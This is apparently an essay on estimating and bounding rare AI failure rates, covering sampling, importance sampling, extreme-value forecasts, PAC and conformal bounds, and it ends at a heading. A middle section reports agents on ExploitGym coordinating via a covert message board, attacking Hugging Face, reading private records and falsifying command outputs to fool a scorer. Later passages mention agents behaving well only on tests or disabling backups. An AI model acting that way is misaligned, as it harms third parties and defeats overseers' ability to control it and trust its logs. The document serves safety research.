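Suppose a chatbot receives about 4.2 billion messages a day, and one in ten million asks for help with a weapon of mass destruction. That would be about 420 requests a day, or 1.5 million in ten years. To give no more than one harmful answer in that time, the chatbot could fail on only one in 1.5 million of these requests. But people who want such an answer will ask again. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that safety training often makes unwanted outputs improbable without eliminating them. A persistent user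 can therefore eventually get one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how sampling many answers to the same request affects the chance of getting a harmful one. It tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge labelled the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate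 than that, but false alarms could still account for part of the increase.

Honest customers retry too, mostly on tasks that went badly. Suppose one coding task in a thousand is difficult and a hundred times as likely as the others to end in data loss. If customers run each difficult task twenty times instead of once, total runs rise by only 2%, but expected losses rise 2.7-fold. Rewording a request can also change the risk, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

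A tolerable failure rate per task can also imply a much lower rate per step. If a typical task includes 100 commands that could each destroy data, the agent can fail on at most 2.7 in a trillion commands. When customers give the agent longer projects, the failure rate per task will rise even if the rate per command stays the same.

### Failures that happen together

Of the figures so far, only the chances of having no incident or at least one depend on whether failures are independent. Expected counts add up the same way regardless. But the number of customers who lose their data at once depends almost entirely on how failures are related.

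Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a single confusing software update can make thousands of them fail together. The next table holds the failure rate at 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and varies only how many tasks fail together. In the last row, either every task on a given day fails or none does.

| Tasks that fail together | Chance of any loss in ten years | Number of losses if it happens | Expected losses |
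|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Perfect correlation makes a loss much less likely in any given decade but combines scattered losses into a single very large one. A company with the middle row's agent would almost certainly go ten years without a failure, and would have very little warning before one happened. Its staff could help one customer rebuild a database, but they would then have a thousand customers to help on the same day.

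### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, failures of this kind spread among OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is from Redwood Research.

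The agents had much in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the specified route, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been assigned one of these targets. Many also believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify cheats, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer.

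The message board then made each agent's behavior depend on what the others had done. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another repeated it and posted the method. Participation quickly rose from about 20% of the board's agents to over 90%. Agents also gave one another orders. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It appointed recruiters, who pressed other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. One reluctant agent apparently gave in after a recruiter argued that the agent's task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others.

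Orders don't seem to have been the main influence, though. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, while only 25 had a direct assignment and 21 mentioned helping their peers. A useful discovery evidently spread faster than instructions did. Agents also restrained each other, but rarely. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Only one agent appears to have refused to take part, and none alerted a human. These findings depend heavily on analysis by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that supplied about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

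Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents in the test gives a failure rate of a few percent at most. The rate would be the same if 700 agents had each misbehaved alone, against different targets and on different days, but Hugging Face would have had much less to deal with. Wijk and colleagues think the group also did things that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done.

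A simple model shows what such spreading does to a target rate. If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R)

failures in total, as long as R is below 1. With R = 0.9 the total is ten, so initial failures have to be ten times rarer than the basic formula suggests. If R is 1 or more, failures can keep spreading until they run out of systems to affect or somebody stops them. The Hugging Face incident doesn't provide a value of R for the coding agent, whose copies have possible tasks and little reason to consult one another. It does show that R can be high among agents that can communicate and want the same thing.

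Großmann adds that failures could spread if an AI system copied itself to other machines, and could grow more common because competition might gradually favor systems that perform well at the expense of alignment. He also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but followed their ethical principles less well, even though developers had trained the underlying models on those principles. A failure rate measured on single agents may therefore underestimate the rate for groups.

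### When a rate times a loss is the wrong target

Multiplying the failure rate by the loss per failure gives a sensible target when losses are small, recoverable and roughly additive. Suppose the coding agent garbles a file in one task in 10,000 and each repair costs $50. At 100 repairs a day, the company loses $5,000 daily. A better model that cost $1 million and halved the failure rate would pay for itself in 400 days. The company can treat garbled files as a business expense because the harm from each one doesn't grow as they accumulate, and every customer gets the file back.

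Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size can mislead when the loss is permanent. It treats the certain loss of one hospital's records as equal to a 1% chance of losing the records of a hundred hospitals at once. Neighboring hospitals can take one hospital's patients while it reconstructs their histories, but no region could easily absorb the patients of a hundred. Averaging also assumes that good years will make up for bad ones, which they can't do after a loss that bankrupts the company or kills most people.

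For such losses, the company should limit both the chance that they ever happen and their size. Limiting the chance alone is not enough, because the agent in the table that destroys a million databases together is also the most likely to go a decade without a loss. A target of one expected loss doesn't provide much protection against a mass failure either. By Markov's inequality, which holds however failures are correlated, it guarantees only that the chance of a hundred or more losses in the decade is at most 1%. To guarantee a chance of at most 0.01%, the company needs a failure rate a hundred times lower or separate evidence that failures won't occur together.

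The Hugging Face incident was partly recoverable. Hugging Face could revoke the agents' access, but they had already read private records, which it couldn't undo. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot", which people can learn from only if they are still able to act afterwards.

### How much defenses can contribute

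The company doesn't have to rely only on the model's low failure rate for safety, because it can also block failures, detect them and repair the damage. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but he agrees that many applications don't need perfect behavior. He recommends monitoring continuously and preparing to respond quickly.

For the coding agent, the rate of permanent loss is

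the agent's failure rate × Pr[no defense blocks the action] × Pr[nobody can restore the data],

where the last two probabilities apply to cases in which the agent has already failed. Suppose the approval screen blocks 99% of unauthorized deletions and backups restore the data in 99.9% of the remaining cases. Only one failure in 100,000 then causes a permanent loss. The agent could attempt an unauthorized deletion once in 37,000 tasks and the company would still meet its target.

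This greatly reduces what the model has to achieve, but it depends on the defenses working when the agent fails. If 1% of the agent's failures also disable both the approval screen and the backups, about one failure in 100 gets through. The agent's own failure rate then has to be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, a thousand times lower than before. An agent with an unintended goal may disable the backups deliberately, which a confused agent has no particular reason to do. Restoring a few databases under normal conditions would therefore give the company a poor estimate of how often its backups will work when the agent fails.

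OpenAI's experience in July is a reason for caution about both detecting and repairing failures. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced software that agents were misusing and erased a message board they had used. It approved new experiments the next day, and by the following evening agents had built another board. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 agent records and found that at least 96 contained commands whose output an agent had falsified. These falsifications were small tests aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, but if a company relies on such records to detect failures, agents can weaken its defense. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, most of their runs had already stopped, probably because of some outside process.

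Some defenses work best against correlated failures. If a faulty update made every copy of the coding agent destroy data and the company took an hour to notice, about 42,000 tasks would fail. Releasing the update to 1% of customers first would reduce that to about 420. A staged release wouldn't help against a flaw that stays dormant until a certain date, because every copy would pass the trial period and then fail together. Backups that the agent can't reach would still help, if the company could restore thousands of databases at once.

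The company therefore sets a target for the service as a whole of at most 2.7 permanent losses per ten billion tasks and at most a 0.01% chance in ten years that a hundred or more customers lose data. It can allow the agent a higher failure rate only to the extent that it has evidence of how well the defenses work after the agent has failed. Without that evidence, the agent has to meet the whole target alone, and confirming directly that it does would take more than ten billion tests without a failure.

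## Estimating a small failure rate from tests

### What clean tests can show

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1−p)^n. That probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A company that sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

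If the coding agent had to meet the whole target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ by itself, the company would need about 11 billion tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as the agent performs for customers in thirty years. At ten cents each, the tests would cost over a billion dollars. One failure would raise the number required to about 17 billion. If the company retrained the agent to correct that failure, the result would be a new model, and strictly speaking the company would have to start testing again.

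| Clean tests | Time at a million a day | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the next ten years are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 day | 3 in a million | 0.03% |
| 365 million | 1 year | 8.2 in a billion | 9% |
| 3.65 billion | 10 years | 8.2 in ten billion | 50% |
| 11 billion | 30 years | 2.7 in ten billion | 75% |

The last column follows an argument about safety-critical software from Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For someone who starts out regarding every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of completing N more tasks without a failure, after n tasks without one, is about n/(n+N). Ten years without a failure therefore give only even odds of another ten. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the software can be more confident, but most of that confidence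 comes from those reasons rather than the tests.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same limit that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Under the 3/n rule, showing that an aircraft's control software fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also rejected the popular remedy of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Voting helps enormously if the versions fail independently, but nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to a company that assumes its approval screen and backups fail independently of its agent.

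Still, good defenses make testing far more practical. If the approval screen and backups work normally when the agent fails, the agent can fail once in 37,000 tasks and still meet the target. The company could confirm that rate with 110,000 tests without a failure, equivalent to under three hours of ordinary use. If 1% of the agent's failures also disable both defenses, the company needs about 110 million tests without a failure, or almost four months of use.

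The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the mix of tasks the agent will receive, but it assumes nothing about how the model works. If failures always affect a thousand similar tasks at once, a thousand similar tests count as one, and the company needs 11 trillion clean tests. The rule also doesn't apply if the agent receives a different mix of tasks or behaves better when it recognizes a test. Methods that need fewer tests use more information than whether each test passed, but they share these weaknesses and add assumptions of their own.

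### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A clean test doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues measure this with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. Even if no query in a small test has produced a failure, the largest elicitation probabilities may grow steadily with the number of queries, and a forecaster can extend the trend. The procedure has four steps:

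1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find S, the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the answer back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which log S is nearly linear in ψ.

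Suppose that the elicitation probability of the riskiest task is typically 10⁻⁶ in a test of 100 tasks and 10⁻⁴ in a test of 1,000. Along a line through these two points, the exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in tasks. The forecast probability is then 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 tasks, 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest of a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using queries that another model wrote to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Fitting a log-normal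 curve to all the queries did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, which suggests that typical queries are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

In most of these experiments, the measured behavior was a single fixed harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without sampling. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but each query needed 100 to 500 samples.

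The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test tasks to the coding agent's 3.65 billion tasks in ten years would be more than a millionfold increase. The forecast also rests on only ten queries, and a kind of query that is missing from the sample can't affect the line. If an agent always destroys data on one task in a million and never does on the rest, a sample of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly miss the bad task, so there is no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which the forecast doesn't allow for.

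### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring a small elicitation probability for a single query can take thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each harmful request to expose the rare failures of Llama-3.1-8B and other models. Because this takes a lot of compute, they also used importance sampling. They drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails much more often, and then corrected for the difference between the two versions.

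Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to the request, and q(y) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers from the unsafe version, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of h(y) · p(y)/q(y) over the k answers.

Suppose the coding agent destroys data on a certain task once in a million attempts, and an unsafe version does so once in ten, in the same ways. Each failure has a weight p/q of 1/100,000. A thousand attempts by the unsafe version yield about 100 failures, so the formula gives 100/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. The original agent would need about 100 million attempts to produce 100 failures.

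Angell and colleagues built the unsafe version by activation steering. They averaged a model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then added the difference to the activations while the model wrote. A version that differs too much from the original produces erratic weights, so they could also blend its token probabilities with the original's or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings by automatic search on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000.

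Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the unsafe version exaggerates only some of the ways to fail. Suppose the agent deletes files once in a million attempts and corrupts a database nine times in a million. Its unsafe version deletes files in one attempt out of ten but corrupts databases only once in ten million. In a run of 1,000 attempts, the only failures will almost always be deletions, and the estimate will be about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. About one run in 10,000 will include a corrupted database with a weight of 90, which will raise the estimate to about 9%. The average over many runs is correct, but a company that does only one run will almost certainly get an answer that is too low and see nothing wrong in the results.

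Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They object that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build the unsafe version, and that such examples are hard to find when the failure is very rare. Their own method trains a copy of the model to fail more often. The training uses a smooth substitute for the failure, which gives a signal before any failure has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and grows when a few samples start to dominate the estimate.

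Yang and colleagues tested this method on over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens in the output, and its probability was below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 samples per estimate gave a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. These results are useful because the researchers had independent estimates of the true probabilities, which they could get partly because the events were simple and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. An event such as destroying a database is much harder to represent with a smooth substitute.

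The judge limits what any of these methods can establish. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, even a perfect estimator will give a failure rate of about one in a million for a model that never fails. Missing a type of harm is the more dangerous error, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

An accurate estimate for one request may also give the company little information about the next. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million attempts, a rate far too low for their 10,000-sample comparison runs to confirm. For the most dangerous of 25 innocent rewordings, the estimate was 28%. They then measured 30% of a set of 7,725 rewordings and predicted the highest risk among the rest quite well.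 But they split the set at random, so practically all of the unseen requests were rewordings of ones they had already measured. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can predict the risk of a new kind of request.

### Using partial progress toward a failure

Physicists and chemists have long studied rare events by following a system's progress toward them, and Dorman and colleagues adapted some of these techniques to language models under the name "rare event analysis". They used a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it writes something very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and then accepts or rejects the new version in a way that favors a chosen score, here a standard index of reading difficulty. In effect, this samples from a tilted distribution,

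p_λ(y) ∝ e^(−λφ(y)) p(y),

where φ is the score and a negative λ makes hard-to-read stories more common. The researchers combine samples taken at several values of λ and correct for the tilt.

The method needs a score that rises gradually as the output gets closer to the failure. Reading difficulty can rise gradually, but an agent has either deleted a database or it hasn't. Rewriting one story at a time may also miss kinds of failure that have no near neighbors. When Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own, it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

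*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without building an unsafe version of the model or tilting it. The method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each answer has a weight, and the weights are adjusted so that each group's total stays the same after copying and dropping.

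Suppose that of 1,000 unfinished answers, 990 look ordinary and ten look dangerous. Each starts with a weight of 0.001. The method might continue 500 ordinary answers with a weight of 0.00198 each and 500 copies of the dangerous ones with a weight of 0.00002 each. A failure in one of those copies adds 0.00002 to the estimated failure rate, compared with 0.001 in plain sampling. The method can therefore detect much rarer failures with the same number of answers.

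Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however they group the answers, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. They group answers by the model's internal activations, which can indicate early in an answer whether the rest will be harmful. If the company later decides that overwriting a file also counts as a failure, it can reuse the same samples, whereas an unsafe version built for deletions might not cover overwriting. But if a disaster depends on one unlikely character in a command and nothing earlier in the answer predicts it, no grouping will help, and most runs will give an estimate of zero.

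### Estimating a failure without finding one

Rare inputs are a different problem from rare answers to a fixed request. Wu and Hilton remove the randomness from the model's answers and estimate how often a random input makes it choose a particular next token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true values, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

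They compared two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs that lead to the target token more often than the original distribution would, then reweights them to correct for this. One version adjusts each position in the input separately, according to how much each token usually raises the target's score. Another searches through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter. The first version worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models. Both versions have to find inputs that produce the target.

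Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model would produce a target token from its recorded activations. An activation here is the list of numbers (512 in these models) that determines which token the model picks. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second part. With the full budget, this would turn 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, did barely better than a constant guess.

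Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, but Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, partly because developers might train a model to lower the estimate. They also give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a specified code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate, because treating the codes as random gives about 2⁻²⁵⁶. This works because the hash isn't biased toward the specified code. If somebody had secretly built an exception into the model, the same assumption would give a badly wrong answer.

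Parulekar and Liu replaced the recombination step with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones. Their method starts with a population of artificial activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one activation in ten passes each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a billion.

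The artificial activations come from a distribution fitted to real ones, so the estimate depends on the shape of that distribution's tail. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t distribution, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In their tuning experiments, the normal distribution gave errors about five times as high by their measure. Some estimates with the Student-t distribution were still far too low, which they traced to a poor fit in the tail. The method can also generate activations that no real input produces. They describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate, and nobody has shown that it works on models as large as those companies sell.

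### Deciding which errors matter most

Whether one estimator is better than another depends on which errors are worse. Wu and Hilton's penalty for estimating q when the truth is p is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Wu and Hilton's scoring gives a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 to one ten times too high, and infinity to an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so they used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them. A company testing its agent can't make that adjustment because it doesn't know the true probability.

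Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a penalty that remains finite at zero and can be set to count underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When both errors counted about equally, multilevel splitting did better than recombining activations on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release an agent might prefer that bias, but a large overestimate could lead it to reject an agent that is safe enough.

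The reference values used to check the estimates are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. At the coding agent's target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same number of runs would produce about one failure.

### Attackers, searches and hidden exceptions

All these estimates apply to a stated distribution, and a company usually doesn't know what share of its users will be attackers. *SCARCE* (2026) represents this share with a variable, η, and estimates the chance per conversational turn that a chatbot violates its safety policy. If attackers succeed once in 10,000 turns and honest users cause a violation once in a billion turns, the overall rate is about one in ten million when η is 0.1% and one in a million when η is 1%. Reporting the rate for several values of η is more honest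 than choosing one, though the company still has to guess what the attackers will try.

The agent's search for high-scoring plans can also change the distribution. The company should therefore estimate the failure rate of the complete agent, including its search, or multiply the failure rate per plan by the number of plans the agent compares.

Failure rates are even harder to estimate for a model that behaves well only in training. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input it could meet in use, and estimating how often it would cause a catastrophe on those inputs. Catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that no model could cause one by accident, because otherwise the estimate would mostly reflect ordinary confusion on strange inputs. Suppose that real customers' tasks make up a trillionth of this distribution.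 A model that betrayed every customer but behaved well on all other inputs would have a failure rate of 10⁻¹², a thousand times lower than the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments. If it betrayed one customer in a million, the estimator would have to distinguish 10⁻¹⁸ from zero.

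## Using high-probability guarantees from learning theory

### The price of choosing a model after seeing the data

Tests estimate how often a finished model fails. Learning theorists instead prove guarantees about the training procedure, so a developer can know without separate testing that the resulting model probably fails rarely. The best-known framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A model is "approximately correct" if its failure rate is at most ε, and training must produce such a model with probability at least 1−δ.

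Suppose training picks a model from a finite set H, called the hypothesis class, and the chosen model makes no mistakes on m independent training examples. The guarantee holds if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of models in the set. The proof is short. A model with a failure rate above ε gets through m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such models, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most |H|e^(−εm). The formula keeps this chance below δ.

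If H contains one model and δ is 5%, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule for clean tests, and guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million takes 3 million examples. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 trillion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹³ and the same guarantee takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ examples. The coding agent would take 30 billion years to perform that many tasks. With a trillion examples, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 1,100%. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous because every model satisfies it.

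The gap between 3 million and 10¹⁹ comes from choosing the model after seeing the data. A network this large can fit almost any set of examples, so its success on the ones it learned from is weak evidence that it will succeed on new ones. Fresh tests can't have influenced the choice of model, so a developer who can collect them needs far fewer.

### Shorter descriptions and tighter bounds

The PAC formula treats every model in H as equally plausible. A developer can get a tighter bound by giving each model h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, with higher probabilities for models that have short descriptions. PAC-Bayes bounds develop this idea for procedures that choose a model at random. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a simpler version for a single model:

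R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

Here R̂(h) is the average loss on m training documents, R(h) is the expected loss on new documents from the same source, and Δ is the range of possible losses. If C bits are enough to reconstruct the model, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

Lotfi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model under restrictions that let it be compressed into a small file. They proved that it predicts the next token wrongly at most 96.41% of the time, while random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. An ordinary model of the same size predicted text much better, needing 4.35 bits per token compared with 10.53 for the compressed model, but its error bound was 100%. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a model with little practical use.

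Later bounds cover better models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points, which extends the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The bounds still apply only to compressed versions of the models, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives bounds on the gap between training and test performance that shrink as models and their training data grow together.

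The results closest to the coding agent concern reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, for example by running a program's tests. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took the pretrained model as given and counted only the bits needed to describe the change from further training. They compressed this change to as little as a single adjustable number. In mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the accuracy they could guarantee was within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured.

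A gap of that size is impressive for accuracy but too large to be useful for rare failures. Zhu and colleagues' formula allows a gap of at least 19 percentage points for a 1,000-bit change, 10,000 training prompts and 95% confidence. Reducing the gap to one in a million would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ prompts, or nearly a million years of the coding agent's work.

### Calibrating how cautious the agent is

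Conformal risk control adjusts one setting that controls how cautious a finished model is. Suppose the company sends the agent's riskiest changes to a human reviewer, who catches any change that would break the customer's program. Sending more changes never increases the number of broken programs. The company tries several settings on the same 999 calibration tasks.

| Share of changes reviewed | Broken programs in 999 tasks | (Broken programs + 1) / 1,000 |
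|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 13 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.4% |

For a target of α = 1%, the rule in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) selects the least cautious setting with a last-column figure of at most 1%. The company therefore reviews 10% of changes, and the theorem guarantees that the next task ends in a broken program with probability at most 1%.

To see why, suppose the company could see all 1,000 tasks, including the next one, and chose the least cautious setting that breaks at most ten programs. A task drawn at random from the thousand would then have at most a 1% chance of failing. The actual rule is at least as cautious, because it counts the unseen task as a failure. The next task is equivalent to a random draw from the thousand if the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely.

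*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 1% is an average over both the calibration data and the next task. An unlucky set of calibration tasks can lead the company to choose a setting whose true failure rate is above 1%. A related method, Learn-Then-Test, bounds the failure rate of the chosen setting with a stated confidence. *CARE* (2026) uses it to limit omissions in AI-written medical summaries. But the failures can still be concentrated in one group. If 1% of customers write in an obscure programming language, the agent could break every one of their programs and still meet the target.

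Very low targets again require a lot of data. Even with no failures in n calibration tasks, the figure in the last column would be 1/(n+1), so a target of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ requires about 3.7 billion. With fewer tasks, the rule sends every change to the reviewer.

Exchangeability fails when someone picks tasks with the setting in mind. For example, attackers might learn which harmful changes escape review. If they send one task in ten and always succeed, the failure rate rises from 1% to about 11%. The agent could cause a similar failure by recognizing calibration tasks and behaving well on them. The company would then choose a lax setting and discover the real failure rate only in use.

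### When the mix of tasks changes

A distributionally robust bound still holds under moderate changes in the mix of tasks. If the company wants a 1% limit to hold even when some tasks become up to ten times as likely, it can calibrate to 0.1%, which takes at least 999 tasks without a failure.

A limit on KL divergence would protect customers much less, since it can let a very rare failure become common. The company must also justify whatever limit it chooses. Test data can't show how much the mix of tasks will change in the future, and if a kind of task that had zero probability in the tests later appears, it violates any limit on the factor by which a task's probability can grow.

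In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose testing rare situations separately. They note that a PAC guarantee relates performance on samples to expected performance under the same loss and distribution, so it can't be used to detect that the loss was wrong. For example, a self-driving model that imitates people can improve its average score on wide roads while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. They would therefore draw many requirements at random from a larger population, each with its own situations, loss and limit on that loss, and bound how badly the model violates unseen requirements. Because each requirement has its own limit, better driving on wide roads can't make up for hitting obstacles.

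Their simplest method estimates the gap between old and new requirements to within 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, with 95% confidence. It needs about 3,500 new requirements and ten examples of each. Somebody still has to assemble a population of requirements that represents what people want. The average violation rate can also be low even if the model always violates one of them.

### Limiting the number of mistakes

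Online mistake bounds require no assumption about which tasks arrive. Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate rules for deciding which deletions a customer has authorized, and one of them is always right. For each request, the agent follows the majority of the rules that have never been wrong. Each time the agent makes a mistake, the company discards the rules that were wrong, which are at least half of those remaining. After nine mistakes only a correct rule would be left, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes, even if an attacker writes every request.

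In general, this procedure makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, that limit is 16 trillion mistakes, more than the number of tasks the coding agent performs in 40,000 years. Even nine mistakes could destroy the records of nine hospitals. The mistakes can also come late, because an attacker can wait years before sending a request that most of the remaining rules get wrong.

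The agent can avoid all mistakes by asking a person whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the agent asks at most 999 questions. This guarantee holds in the worst case, provided that one of the rules is right and the person always answers correctly.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines conformal methods with the online approach. Its method adjusts an agent's caution during use and bounds the rate of violations without assuming a distribution, but it has to observe the loss after every step. The company couldn't supply that loss for a hidden command that deletes records months later.

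### A safety case based on debate

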